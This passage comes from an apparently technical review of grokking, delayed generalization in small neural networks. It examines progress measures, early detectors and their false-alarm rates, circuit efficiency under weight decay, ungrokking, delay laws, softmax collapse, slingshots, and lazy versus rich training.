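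One candidate comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many different parameter settings give the same outputs. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, applied its local learning coefficient, written λ, to networks that add modulo a prime. The coefficient describes how much room there is around a solution. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum. For small ε, and leaving out a factor that changes more slowly,

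V(ε) ≈ c·ε^λ,

where c is a constant. If ε shrinks to a hundredth, the volume shrinks to a hundredth when λ = 1 but only to a tenth when λ = 1/2. A lower λ therefore means that more of the surrounding weight settings work almost as well, and the theory counts such a solution as simpler. Among solutions that fit the data equally well, Bayesian statistics increasingly favours the one with the lowest λ as the amount of data grows.

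Cullen and colleagues estimated λ from the training data alone, in two-layer networks whose neurons square their input. Across 100 runs of addition modulo 53, the average λ rose to a peak and then fell as accuracy on unseen sums improved, while training accuracy hardly changed. The estimate doesn't require knowing the algorithm, so it may be useful for tasks with no known solution. However, the final λ grew in proportion to network width, even though networks of every width generalized, so no single value marks a general solution. The theory describes which solution is statistically preferred but does not predict when gradient descent will reach it.

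The local learning coefficient λ can also fail to distinguish a heuristic from a general algorithm. In the two-weight model trained only on 1 + 1 = 2, every pair of weights on the line w₁ + w₂ = 2 has λ = 1/2 for a squared-error loss. The heuristic at (0, 2) and correct addition at (1, 1) are both on this line, so they have the same λ, although their parameter norms differ.

Clauw, Stramaglia and Marinazzo (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition*, measured how neurons share information. Neurons are redundant if they hold the same information and synergistic if they hold information jointly that none of them holds alone. For n variables Z₁ to Zₙ, the measure is

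Ω = (n − 2)H(Z) + Σⱼ [H(Zⱼ) − H(Z without Zⱼ)],

where H is entropy, the amount of uncertainty in bits. Three copies of one coin flip give Ω = +1, which indicates redundancy. Two separate flips plus a record of whether they match give Ω = −1, which indicates synergy, because the record reveals nothing about either flip until one knows the other.

Clauw and colleagues trained small networks to add modulo 97 and sorted the 250 hidden neurons into ten groups to make synergy manageable to calculate. Synergy peaked early in training in the networks with weight decay of 0.1 or 2, which later grokked, and was lower in those with weight decay of 10 or 50, which never grokked. An early peak might therefore help predict which networks will grok, but the evidence covers only a few settings, and Clauw and colleagues say the idea still needs statistical tests and a wider variety of models.

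A different approach measures how far a network's weights can be compressed. *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (2024), by DeMoss and colleagues, uses lossy compression, which discards detail as JPEG does. The method simplifies the weights while keeping the network's loss within a chosen tolerance, and the size of the compressed result gives an upper limit on the network's complexity. Complexity rises while the network memorizes and falls when it generalizes, and this pattern holds for different tolerances. Because the fall accompanies generalization, it is more useful as evidence that a simpler solution has replaced a complex one than as a way to predict the change.

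### Early detectors and their false alarms

Several detectors from 2026 aim to warn of the jump in test accuracy before it happens. A detector's lead time means little without a false-alarm rate from networks that never grok. Even a useless alarm that went off at the first step of every run would never miss a case and would have the longest possible lead time if it were tested only on networks that eventually grok.

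*ILDR* (Golwala, 2026) proposed a detector based on the inter/intra-class distance ratio (ILDR), which measures how a network groups its inputs internally. The ratio is the average squared distance between the centres of different answer groups divided by the average squared spread within each group, calculated on held-out inputs. It rises when the network represents inputs with the same answer alike and keeps different answers apart, which resembles the definition of a coherent world model. The detector triggers when the ratio reaches 2.5 times its value at step 3,000.

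In eight runs of multiplication modulo 97, test accuracy jumped between steps 4,200 and 5,900. The alarm came 950 steps before the jump on average, with a standard deviation of 250. In single runs, it came 2,900 steps before the jump for modular division and 14,800 steps before it for rearrangements of five objects. The parameter norm, which Golwala also tracked, usually crossed its own threshold only after the jump.

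The alarm did not show how soon a network would finish generalizing. Golwala stopped five runs 200 steps after the alarm, and their accuracy ranged from 7.1% to 99.3%. With 40% of the table as training data, the alarm came 500 steps after the jump in accuracy. The lead times come from networks that grokked, so they can't be used to estimate a false-alarm rate. The method also needs held-out inputs with known correct answers, and anyone who has those can already track the test loss.

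*Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (Xu, 2026) tested a detector called the commutator defect. The detector takes a small training step on one batch of examples, then another on a second batch. It then repeats this from the same starting weights with the batches in the opposite order, and measures the gap between the two sets of final weights. If the slope of the loss is the same everywhere nearby, there is no gap. A large gap means that the loss surface is strongly curved.

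Xu measured the defect on two tasks: turning commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions, and tracking how deeply brackets are nested. On the command task, the defect rose before test accuracy jumped in 11 of the 12 runs that grokked, but the lead ranged from 800 to 112,000 steps, which makes it a poor guide to timing. Two runs with the same learning rate triggered the alarm at step 1,500, but one generalized at step 4,000 and the other at step 16,000. False alarms are also a concern. The alarm requires a tenfold rise and a minimum absolute value, and in Xu's earlier experiments on modular arithmetic, curvature grew 30- to 50-fold in networks that never grokked.

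A third detector does have a false-alarm rate. In *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*, Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026) recorded the probability a network gave to the correct answer on each of 100 training examples. They fitted a linear model to how these probabilities changed over short periods, and treated a large fitting error as a sign that the network was entering a transition. They tested the alarm on five runs of modular addition that grokked and twelve that did not.

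| Alarm setting | Grokking runs detected | False alarms | Median lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 5 of 5 | 11 of 12 | 1,774 steps |
| Main setting | 4 of 5 | 6 of 12 | 1,068 steps |
| Strict | 2 of 5 | 3 of 12 | not reported |

With so few runs, the 95% interval for the median lead at the main setting is wide, from 142 to 2,426 steps. The same setting detected no grokking in another group of runs. Wang and colleagues therefore present the method as a way to find periods worth inspecting and do not claim that it predicts grokking in general.

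None of these studies shows that a measure can forecast the change to a general solution in a model whose final solution is unknown. Several of the measures can be used without knowing the algorithm, but the researchers tested them on tasks with a known rule, mostly ones that small networks were already known to grok. Xu's experiments come somewhat closer because they did not require working out the networks' algorithms first. Hoogland and colleagues (2025), cited by Cullen and colleagues, found that changes in the local learning coefficient of small language models corresponded to emerging linguistic abilities. That supports using the measure on models nobody has fully analyzed, but matching its changes to abilities is easier than predicting whether a general algorithm will replace a model's heuristics.

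## Why weight decay can favour the general algorithm

Progress measures show a general circuit growing inside a network that already answers every training example correctly, but they do not explain why it grows. Premise 2 of the transience claim requires some pressure that favours the general solution over the existing one. Varma, Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) proposed and tested an account of that pressure for small networks trained with weight decay. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, they argue that the general circuit takes over because it produces larger logits from smaller weights.

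### Circuit efficiency

The networks in their experiments minimize

L(θ) = −(1/D) Σ log p(correct answer) + (α/2)‖θ‖²,

where the sum runs over the D training examples and α sets the strength of weight decay. The first term, called the cross-entropy, keeps falling after every answer is right. Suppose a network chooses among 113 answers, and the correct logit is 5 above all the others. The correct answer then has a probability of 0.57, and the cross-entropy is 0.56. If the network doubles its logits, the lead grows to 10 and the cross-entropy drops to about 0.005.

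But larger logits usually require larger weights, which the second term penalizes. Training settles where increasing the weights further would raise this penalty as much as it lowers the first term.

If the network contains both a memorizing circuit and a general one, their logits add up on the training examples, and the cross-entropy depends only on the total. The network can therefore keep the same training answers at a lower norm by strengthening the circuit that needs less norm per unit of logit, which Varma and colleagues call the more efficient circuit, and weakening the other. This can happen in small steps that each lower the objective, while training accuracy stays at 100%.

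### Three conditions for grokking

On this account, grokking requires both a memorizing circuit and a general circuit that is more efficient but slower to learn. If the general circuit were just as quick to learn, it would dominate from the beginning and there would be no delay.

To check that these conditions are enough, Varma and colleagues built a simulation that replaces the learned circuits with two fixed lookup tables, one general and one memorizing. Both tables give the right answer on the training data, but on the test data the general table is right and the memorizing table is confidently wrong. Gradient descent adjusts only how strongly each table contributes to the logits. Each table's strength is the product of two numbers. One starts at zero, and the starting value of the other controls how fast the strength grows.

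| Simulation | Norm of general / memorizing table | Starting value, general / memorizing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three conditions | 1 / 2 | 0.005 / 1 | Test loss falls long after training loss |
| General table less efficient | 4 / 2 | 0.005 / 1 | Test loss stays high |
| Equal learning speeds | 1 / 2 | 1 / 1 | Test loss falls together with training loss |

In the first simulation, the general table did not grow noticeably until about step 2,500. It then replaced the memorizing table, and the total norm fell.

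The general circuit need not replace the memorizing one completely. Varma and colleagues assume that scaling a circuit's logits by a factor w multiplies its norm by w^(1/κ). In a simple network, κ would be the number of layers, because multiplying all the weights by c multiplies the output by c^κ. They prove that if κ is 2 or more, the best solution uses only the most efficient circuit. If κ is less than 2, each circuit keeps a share proportional to P^(−2κ/(2−κ)), where P is its norm at a standard logit size. The simulation used κ = 1.2, which makes the exponent −3. A table with half the norm of the memorizing table therefore ends up eight times as strong, and the memorizing table keeps a ninth of the total.

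The simulation shows that the three conditions can produce grokking, but not that real networks meet them. For modular addition, Nanda and colleagues had identified a general circuit and shown that it develops after memorization. Varma and colleagues followed a real network and separated its logits into the waves of Fourier multiplication and the remainder, which they attributed to memorization. The norm reached its peak by step 200, when training accuracy was already perfect. By step 1,500 the general circuit's logit for the correct answer was larger than the memorizing circuit's, and by step 6,000 the network generalized well. This separation tends to overstate the general circuit's output, because some of the memorizing circuit's output falls into the waves. Why general circuits develop more slowly remains unexplained.

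### The critical dataset size

Varma and colleagues explain why a general circuit should be more efficient by considering what happens when a trained network receives one more example. A general circuit always gives the right answer already, so it doesn't have to change and its norm can stay the same. A memorizing circuit almost always gives the wrong answer, so the network has to add something to its weights. As the dataset grows, therefore, only memorization needs a larger norm.

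As an invented example, suppose memorizing requires a squared norm of 0.05 per training example to produce logits of a given size, while the general circuit requires 100 however many examples there are. Memorizing then requires 50 for 1,000 examples and 200 for 4,000. The two solutions require the same squared norm when 0.05 × D = 100, so the critical dataset size is D = 2,000. Weight decay favours the general circuit above this size and the memorizing one below it.

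The strength of weight decay, α, does not affect which circuit has the lower penalty, because doubling α doubles the penalty on both. Stronger decay may speed up the change to the general circuit, but it should not alter which circuit the network ends up using.

To test this, Varma and colleagues needed networks that contained only one kind of circuit. They produced pure memorization by training one-layer transformers on sums modulo 113 with random answers, which no rule can predict. To get nearly pure general circuits, they trained on large parts of the real table and checked that the waves of Fourier multiplication made up more than 95% of the size of the logits. They then varied the dataset size, the weight decay and the random starting weights. For logits of a given size, the memorizing networks needed a larger norm when they had more examples to store, while the general networks needed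 the same norm at every dataset size.

Efficiency varied widely around these averages, and some memorizing networks were more efficient than some general ones. The random starting weights had a large effect, possibly because they determine which frequencies a network uses. Tests with random answers may also make memorizing real sums look less efficient than it is. A network that gives the same answer for a + b and b + a needs to store only one of each pair, and Varma and colleagues mention that some memorizing circuits do this. Such a circuit is also right on mirrored sums it was not trained on, so it is already somewhat like a heuristic.

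Ordinary training also shows a threshold in dataset size. *Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective* (2024) reports that small transformers trained on modular sums never generalized below a certain dataset size. Above it, the time to generalize fell from 3,500 steps to 500 as the dataset grew. This threshold also depends on how long the networks trained, so it may differ from the dataset size at which the memorizing and general algorithms are equally efficient.

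### Ungrokking and semi-grokking

Nobody had tested the theory's prediction that a network that has grokked should lose its general algorithm if it continues training on fewer examples than the critical size. With so few examples, memorization can fit the data with smaller weights than the general algorithm needs. Varma and colleagues call this loss ungrokking.

They trained networks on the full table of 12,769 sums and then continued training on subsets as small as 390. Training accuracy stayed perfect. With the smallest subsets, accuracy on the rest of the table fell from 100% to nearly zero, while with larger ones it stayed high, with a sharp transition between the two. The curves for different strengths of weight decay almost coincided, as the theory predicts. They also found ungrokking on other modular operations and on groups of rearrangements, and in most of those tasks the transition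 point again did not depend on weight decay.

Ungrokking is the most convincing evidence for the theory. Networks often lose old abilities when they train on new material, but here the researchers only removed examples. The general algorithm was still right on every remaining example, yet training replaced it. Weight decay therefore doesn't inherently favour general solutions. Ungrokking also qualifies premise 4, because a general solution may last only while there is enough training data to support it.

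Near the critical size, the two circuits are about equally efficient, and a network might end up with a mixture of both. Its accuracy would then rise late, as in grokking, but stop at an intermediate level. To look for this pattern, called semi-grokking, Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 sums, or about 12 to 16% of the table. At least six networks clearly showed the pattern at the end of training, including one with 83% accuracy.

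Semi-grokking supports the theory less strongly than ungrokking does. The theory didn't require it, since one circuit could also dominate completely, and only about 3% of the runs ended that way. Some of those runs may have been unfinished. One network trained on 1,532 sums reached 55% test accuracy after 8 million epochs and stayed there for another 10 million. Its norm then dropped suddenly and its accuracy rose to 100%. Varma and colleagues suspect it had learned a more efficient version of the general circuit, and expect that many of the semi-grokking runs would have generalized fully with more training.

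Comparing the two experiments also casts doubt on premise 3, that gradient descent reaches the general solution in the time available. Networks that began with the general algorithm kept about 70% test accuracy with only 800 to 1,000 sums, while a network trained from random weights needed about 2,000 for similar accuracy. In a related check on small datasets, training always reached a lower loss from a network with the general algorithm than from random weights, so gradient descent from a random start had missed a better solution. Varma and colleagues conclude that a single critical dataset size is an oversimplification, because the starting weights and the course of training affect which circuits the network finds.

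### Why the change is slow

Efficiency determines which circuit wins, but not when. The two-weight model from *The Geometry of Grokking*, trained on 1 + 1 = 2, shows where the delay comes from. Let s = w₁ + w₂ and u = w₁ − w₂. With a squared-error loss of (s − 2)², weight decay of strength λ and very small steps, the two quantities change as follows:

ds/dt = −4(s − 2) − λs
du/dt = −λu.

The training example affects only the sum, which approaches 2 at a rate of about 4. The difference shrinks through weight decay alone, at rate λ. If λ = 0.01, the error in the sum falls to a tenth of its starting value in about 0.6 units of time, while the difference takes about 230 units to shrink by the same factor. Halving the weight decay doubles the time the difference takes.

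*A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir, 2025) proves that the same pattern holds for a broad class of models. When weight decay is very weak, the weights first move almost as they would without it, until they reach a connected set of solutions that typically all fit the training data. They then drift along this set towards a smaller norm, over a time proportional to 1/λ.

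*The Geometry of Grokking* proves a closely related result and gives a geometric reason for it. Near the set of solutions with zero training loss, the gradient of the loss is nearly perpendicular to the set. The gradient returns the weights to the set when they leave it but does not move them along it. Weight decay alone determines that movement, which follows the direction along the set that reduces the norm fastest. In small networks trained on modular addition, the actual updates were closest to this predicted direction while test loss was falling.

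Boursier and colleagues tested their theory on a 20 × 20 table of numbers built from three underlying patterns, with half the entries hidden. The model represented the table as a product of two smaller ones, which allowed more than three patterns. It fitted the visible entries almost immediately, but it used too many patterns and predicted the hidden entries poorly. Much later, as the norm fell, all but three patterns faded and the model recovered the hidden entries.

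The theorem has limits that matter for the transience claim. It describes how the norm falls, but Boursier and colleagues point out that a smaller norm alone does not imply a better test loss. The drift may also stop at a solution with a smaller norm than its neighbours but not the smallest possible, which is another way premise 3 could fail. The theorem also does not cover classification tasks in which a network can fit the training data perfectly, because without weight decay the weights would keep growing. Modular arithmetic with a cross-entropy loss is such a task, so the theorem is only a model of the best-known cases of grokking.

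### Predicting the length of the delay

If the delay is the time weight decay needs to shrink the weights, one should be able to calculate it. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, propose a formula for AdamW, the optimizer used in most grokking experiments. In every step, AdamW multiplies all weights by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate, and then makes an adjustment based on the gradient. If that adjustment is negligible after memorization, each step multiplies the squared norm V by

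(1 − ηλ)² ≈ 1 − 2ηλ.

After T steps, the squared norm has fallen from its value at memorization, V_mem, to V_mem × e^(−2ηλT). It reaches the level of the general solution, V_post, when

T = ln(V_mem / V_post) / (2ηλ).

The delay should therefore be inversely proportional to both the learning rate and the weight decay, and depend only logarithmically on how far apart the two norms are. Truong and colleagues state the law only up to a constant factor, and their version has ηλ where this derivation gives 2ηλ.

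For one-layer transformers trained on arithmetic modulo 97 with learning rate η = 0.001 and weight decay λ = 1, the predicted delay is 500 × ln(V_mem / V_post) steps.

| Task (modulo 97) | V_mem | V_post | Predicted delay | Measured delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 4,297 | 307 | about 1,320 steps | about 960 steps |
| Multiplication | 9,622 | 394 | about 1,600 steps | about 3,320 steps |

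The prediction is nearly 40% too high for addition and less than half the true value for multiplication. Truong and colleagues attribute the longer delay in multiplication to its larger norm ratio, but the delay is about 3.5 times as long as for addition, while the logarithm of the ratio is only 1.2 times as large. Something other than the distance between the norms must slow multiplication down.

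The law is more accurate within a single task. For addition, the delay multiplied by λ and divided by the logarithm of the norm ratio should always be 1/(2η), which is 500 here. When Truong and colleagues varied the weight decay from 0.1 to 1, the average values of this quantity ranged from 434 to 625. With weight decay of 0.01 or below, none of the networks generalized within 15,000 steps. At 2, only three of ten did, after more than 40,000 steps on average, and at 5 none did. Strong decay had kept the networks from reaching a high-norm memorizing solution, so there was no high norm for it to reduce.

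*First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (Truong, Truong and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same team, corrects the formula in two ways. In one-layer transformers, the squared norm fell at only about a quarter of the rate 2ηλ, so the gradient adjustments are evidently not negligible. Test accuracy also jumped well before the norm reached its final value, so the team replaced V_post with a higher threshold. The slower rate lengthens the predicted delay and the higher threshold shortens it, which may explain why the simpler formula was roughly right for addition. After fitting both quantities to a single combination of settings, the team predicted the delays of 26 other runs with an average error of 17.7%, although the longest delay was 41 times the shortest. The error rose to 23.3% when they included other moduli, and it was 67% for modulo 53. The formula is useful for extrapolating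 from a task that researchers have already measured, but it does not yet predict the delay on a new one.

The follow-up also tested whether the falling norm causes the change by either holding the norm constant or switching off weight decay immediately after memorization. None of the six altered networks grokked, while all three unaltered ones did. The weights had to change direction as well as size. In networks that grokked, the weight vector turned about 47 degrees between memorization and the jump in accuracy, compared with only about 12 degrees in the altered networks. Shrinking every weight by 10% at once made no clear difference to the delay, which makes sense if a uniform reduction mostly makes a network less confident without changing its answers. Weight decay helps because, together with the training loss, it makes the network rearrange its weights. Since holding the norm constant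 also kept the weights from turning, the experiment cannot separate the effects of size and direction, and it covers only one combination of settings.

*The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) concludes that the norm controls the delay before grokking when it determines the scale of the network's outputs. Its influence weakens or disappears in networks with normalization layers. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports that networks can also grok without weight decay, even while their norm keeps rising. The efficiency account is therefore incomplete, as Varma and colleagues acknowledge.

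### Small norms and true rules

The transience claim requires both that weight decay favours solutions with a small norm and that the solution with the smallest norm is the general one. The two-weight model shows what can happen when the second condition fails. Suppose the task is to double the second number and ignore the first. The training example is unchanged, since the inputs 1 and 1 still give 2. The model again reaches (0, 2) first, which is now the correct rule, and weight decay again moves it to (1, 1), where it adds the numbers instead. For the inputs 3 and 4, its output changes from 8, the correct answer, to 7. Its training loss stays low throughout, while its test loss rises.

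In the original version, weight decay led to the right rule only because that rule happened to have the smallest norm. In the altered version, more training would not help, but more varied data would. Adding a second example, in which the inputs 1 and 2 give 4, leaves (0, 2) as the only pair of weights that fits both examples. Among the solutions that fit the data, weight decay favours the one with the smallest norm, whether or not it is the true rule.

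The choice also depends on how the size of the weights is measured. Say the true rule is to return the second number, and the same model is trained on a single example in which the inputs 1 and 2 give 2. Ordinary weight decay, which penalizes squared weights, leads to (0.4, 0.8), which returns 4.4 instead of 4 for the inputs 3 and 4. A penalty on the absolute values of the weights leads to (0, 1), which is the true rule. *Grokking through the Lens of Minimum-Norm Interpolation* (2026) proves a much more general result of this kind. Changing the norm being minimized can change the solution from one that recovers the true rule exactly to one that is useless, even though every solution fits the training data perfectly.

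*Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (2025) likewise finds that ordinary weight decay alone does not produce grokking when the true solution uses only a few of the available weights or patterns. Boursier and colleagues could recover their table with three patterns because their model stored it as a product of two smaller tables. In that form, penalizing squared weights amounts to penalizing the number and strength of the patterns. The same penalty can thus favour different solutions depending on the design of the network.

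In some tasks, the simplest solution is a shortcut. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) describes experiments with images that combined a handwritten digit and a photograph, both of which predicted the label during training. Standard networks tended to learn a shortcut instead of using all the information. Changing the function each neuron applies to its input could steer them towards other features, so what counts as simple for a network depends partly on its design.

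More data can favour a full rule over a shortcut, much as it can favour a general rule over memorization. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) treat learning as compression, where the total description length is the length of the rule plus the number of bits needed to describe whatever the rule fails to predict. Suppose a shortcut takes 10 bits to describe and leaves an average of 0.1 bits per example unexplained, while a full rule takes 500 bits and leaves nothing unexplained. The shortcut gives the shorter total for fewer than 4,900 examples, and the full rule gives the shorter total for more. On a partly artificial benchmark, Marty and colleagues found that neural networks moved from simple to complex features in the order this kind of calculation predicts.

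This gives some support to the transience claim by describing how a heuristic could lose its advantage, but that happens only through the heuristic's errors on the training data. If a shortcut is right on every training example, adding similar examples doesn't increase the weight norm it needs, and weight decay won't favour replacing it unless the general solution has a smaller norm.

Weight decay likewise favours coherence only when a coherent solution needs smaller weights. The objective contains the errors on the training examples and the size of the weights, and neither term directly rewards a network for treating equivalent histories alike. For addition modulo 113, a coherent solution does need only small weights, because each answer belongs to 113 different pairs of numbers and the network can use the same few circles for all of them. The efficiency theory doesn't establish whether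 a coherent model would need smaller weights than a collection of heuristics in a larger task, because Varma and colleagues assume that there are no circuits between the memorizing and general ones.

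## Grokking without weight decay and other pressures towards simplicity

Researchers disagree about whether grokking needs weight decay. If circuit efficiency fully explained grokking, a network trained without weight decay would be under no pressure to replace memorization. Several teams have found no grokking in that case, but others have seen it, sometimes while the parameter norm rose throughout. This disagreement matters for premise 2 of the transience claim, because if other features of training can favour a general solution, the claim does not depend on weight decay alone.

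### Conflicting results

Nanda and colleagues retrained their one-layer transformer without weight decay, and it did not grok. Its excluded loss did not rise either, which suggests that Fourier multiplication never began to form. In *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking*, Xu (2026) trained two-layer transformers to add and multiply modulo 97 at the same time. The models grokked at every positive weight decay Xu tried, but never at zero.

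Other networks have grokked without weight decay, including one that Power and colleagues trained on division. Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, found the same in a small network without attention. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, showed that the same network could grok or fail to grok without weight decay, depending on how it calculated its loss.

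| Experiment | Loss and optimizer | Share of table in training data | Result without weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanda and colleagues, addition modulo 113 | Cross-entropy, Adam | 30% | No grokking |
| Xu, addition and multiplication modulo 97 | Cross-entropy, Adam | 50% | No grokking in 50,000 to 250,000 steps |
| Power and colleagues, division modulo 97 | Cross-entropy, Adam | 50% | Grokking, complete only near step 1,000,000 |
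| Kumar and colleagues, addition modulo 23 | Squared error, plain gradient descent | 90% | Grokking with a rising norm |
| Prieto and colleagues, addition modulo 113 | Cross-entropy, Adam | 40% | Grokking only with a modified loss, with a rising norm |

(Adam is the optimizer AdamW with its weight decay set to zero.)

Training length explains some of the disagreement, since the division run would have looked like a failure if it had stopped at 100,000 steps. But more steps might not have made Nanda and colleagues' network generalize, because it showed no sign of a growing general circuit.

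In *When Data Falls Short*, the networks that grokked with a rising norm and no weight decay learned partly by distillation, copying the answer probabilities of a "teacher" network that had already grokked on a different modulus. Those probabilities carry information that the training answers lack. Without the teacher, a network trained on 30% of the table with no weight decay did not grok in 15,000 steps. The distillation result shows that grokking does not require a falling norm, but not that a network would find the general solution unaided.

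### Softmax collapse

Prieto and colleagues trace many of the failures to rounding errors. The standard formula for turning logits into probabilities, called the softmax, gives the correct answer y the probability

p = 1 / (1 + Σ e^(−(z_y − z_k))),

where z_y is its logit and the sum runs over the wrong answers k. The gradient that pushes the correct logit upwards is proportional to 1 − p. As the correct logit pulls ahead, the terms in the sum shrink, but in exact arithmetic they never reach zero.

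A computer stores only a limited number of digits for each number. In the common 32-bit format, adding anything below about 6 × 10⁻⁸ to 1 leaves exactly 1. Once the correct logit leads every rival by about 17, each rival's term in the softmax is too small to change the sum, and the computed p is exactly 1. The training example then no longer pushes the correct logit upwards. Prieto and colleagues call this softmax collapse. By the same calculation, the required lead is about 8 for 16-bit numbers and 37 for 64-bit numbers.

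Prieto and colleagues trained networks without weight decay and counted the collapsed examples at every epoch. Test accuracy stopped improving when collapse set in. Collapse came later with 64-bit numbers than with 32-bit ones, so the networks generalized further. It came earlier with smaller training sets, which are easier to memorize. In networks trained on 40% of the table, it came before test accuracy had improved at all, even with 64-bit numbers. They also imitated collapse in a network that was already generalizing by removing the correct answers' part of the gradient at epoch 6,000, and learning stopped.

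Logits grow this large because, once all training answers are right, scaling up the weights lowers the loss without changing any answer. Prieto and colleagues found that updates after memorization pointed largely in this scaling direction. In the output layers, the cosine similarity between the two reached 0.9, where 1 would mean the same direction.

Their first remedy, StableMax, replaces the exponential in the softmax with a function that changes more slowly:

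s(x) = x + 1 if x ≥ 0, and s(x) = 1/(1 − x) if x < 0.

For two candidates with logits of 10 and −10, softmax gives the wrong one a probability of about 2 × 10⁻⁹, which 32-bit rounding removes. StableMax gives it 1/122, or about 0.008. With softmax replaced by StableMax and no other change, networks that had stayed at chance on the test data grokked without weight decay, while their norm increased substantially.

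The second remedy, ⊥Grad (read "ortho-grad"), removes the scaling direction from each update. If θ is the weight vector and g the gradient, the network follows

g − ((θ·g)/(θ·θ)) θ.

Removing the part of the gradient (−2, −1) that lies along the weights (3, 4) leaves (−0.8, 0.6), which is at right angles to the weights. A transformer trained this way on subtraction modulo 113 reached 100% test accuracy within 400 steps. Training and test accuracy rose almost together, so there was no grokking in the usual sense. This suggests that the scaling of logits causes the delay in generalization, and that softmax collapse can make it permanent. Weight decay would then help mainly because it pulls the weights back along the scaling direction.

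The remedies address a problem that arises when networks train far beyond perfect training accuracy, and they bring little benefit elsewhere. In a small language model trained for one pass through its text, StableMax lowered the share of words among the model's top five guesses from 60.5% to 51.9%, while ⊥Grad left it nearly unchanged at 59.6%. Softmax collapse is unlikely to hold back a language model that has never memorized its training data, so removing the collapse probably would not replace the model's heuristics.

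### Slingshots

Adam can also restart learning in a network that has stopped. In *The Slingshot Mechanism*, Thilak, Littwin and colleagues (2022) repeated the division experiment without weight decay. After the network had memorized its examples, it entered a cycle they call a slingshot. The norm of the last layer grew quickly while the network's internal features hardly changed. Then the training loss spiked, the network got some training examples wrong, and its features changed rapidly while the norm levelled off. Without weight decay, grokking almost always came at the start of a slingshot.

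Slingshots probably come from the way Adam sets its step sizes. It divides each weight's average gradient by the gradient's recent typical size plus a small constant, ε. If the average and the typical size are both 10⁻⁷, the result is 0.91 with ε = 10⁻⁸, so the weight moves almost as far as it would with a large gradient, but only 0.01 with ε = 10⁻⁵. A small ε therefore allows large steps even when the loss is nearly zero, and in a sharply curved part of the loss surface such steps can move the weights far from where they were.

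As this explanation predicts, the slingshots disappeared when Thilak and colleagues raised ε to 10⁻⁵. They also saw none with plain gradient descent. With the larger ε, the network failed to generalize even after 500,000 steps. But a larger ε shrinks every late update, including any that would have built a general circuit, so the experiment does not establish that the slingshots themselves caused grokking.

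Slingshots are not required for grokking when weight decay is present. Many of the one-layer transformers that Nanda and colleagues trained grokked without slingshots, and Varma and colleagues' efficiency explanation does not depend on them. Nanda and colleagues could produce slingshots by calculating the loss at lower precision, which rounds many gradients to zero. Prieto and colleagues suggest that softmax collapse leads to slingshots by shrinking the typical gradient size that Adam divides by, which makes the next update very large and lets the network escape the collapse. They leave this for further research.

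### Lazy and rich training

Kumar and colleagues place the cause of the delay earlier in training. When a network's weights move very little from their starting values w₀, its output is approximately

f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + ∇f(w₀, x)·(w − w₀).

In lazy training, the gradient ∇f(w₀, x) acts as a fixed set of features, and training only adjusts their coefficients. In rich training, the weights move far enough to change the features. Kumar and colleagues propose that a grokking network first fits the training examples using its random initial features and only later learns features suited to the task.

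The main example is a network that learns y = ½(β·x)², where x has D dimensions and only the direction β matters. A model with fixed features needs on the order of D² examples to generalize, while one that learns features needs on the order of D. With 100 dimensions and a few thousand examples, a network can therefore generalize only by learning features. The network began by fitting the data with a linear function of x, which is useless for this task, and its test loss rose. After one or two thousand epochs, its weights began to align with β and the test loss fell. It was trained without weight decay, and the norm of its weights increased.

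The length of the delay depends on a factor α that multiplies the network's output. If α is 100 times as large, the weights need to move only about a hundredth as far to produce the same change in output, so the features change less. Raising α lengthened the delay, and lowering it eliminated grokking, even in the transformer design of Nanda and colleagues. Large initial weights also make training lazier, which may explain why earlier studies linked them to grokking. *Position* (2025) accordingly attributes grokking to poor initialization, avoidable by starting with smaller weights or scaling up the targets.

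Networks whose initial features suited the task poorly took longer to generalize than networks with better initial features, but they ended with a lower test loss. They had to learn new features, whereas the other networks needed only smaller changes. This is a reason for caution about premise 5, since a partly adequate set of heuristics might likewise weaken the pressure to learn something better.

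Prieto and colleagues dispute how widely this account applies. In deeper networks, or with cross-entropy and no weight decay, changing α altered when the network memorized its data, but no value made it generalize. They think Kumar and colleagues succeeded because of the squared-error loss. This loss gives each output a target value and rises when the output overshoots it, so the network cannot keep improving by scaling up its outputs.

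The choice of loss explains the largest contrast in the table. With cross-entropy, a small training set leads to early collapse, while a larger one may let the network generalize first or give slingshots time to act. The loss explains Xu's failure on half the table less well. Those runs were shorter than the division run and capped gradient size, which may have damped any slingshots. Boursier and colleagues also point to earlier work where the change from lazy to rich training was much later and less sharp without weight decay. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) still describes the causal link between norm and delayed generalization as unclear.

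### Grokking in linear models

Even a model that cannot change its algorithm can produce grokking curves. *Grokking in Linear Estimators* (Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai, 2023) studies a model that outputs a weighted sum of its inputs and learns to copy another model of the same kind. The learning model has no hidden features to reorganize, and gradient descent just reduces the difference between the two sets of weights.

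This difference shrinks at different speeds in different directions. Suppose it starts at 1 in each of two directions, and the training inputs vary a hundred times less along the second (variance 0.01) than along the first (variance 1). With learning rate η and time t, the losses are

training: e^(−4ηt) + 0.01e^(−0.04ηt)
test: e^(−4ηt) + e^(−0.04ηt).

The second direction hardly affects the training loss, but it affects the test loss as much as the first because new inputs vary equally in both directions. At ηt = 2, the training loss has fallen from 1.01 to below 0.01, while the test loss has fallen only from 2 to 0.92. It does not drop below 0.01 until ηt is about 115. The model learns in the same way throughout, but it takes longer to correct errors that barely affect the training loss.

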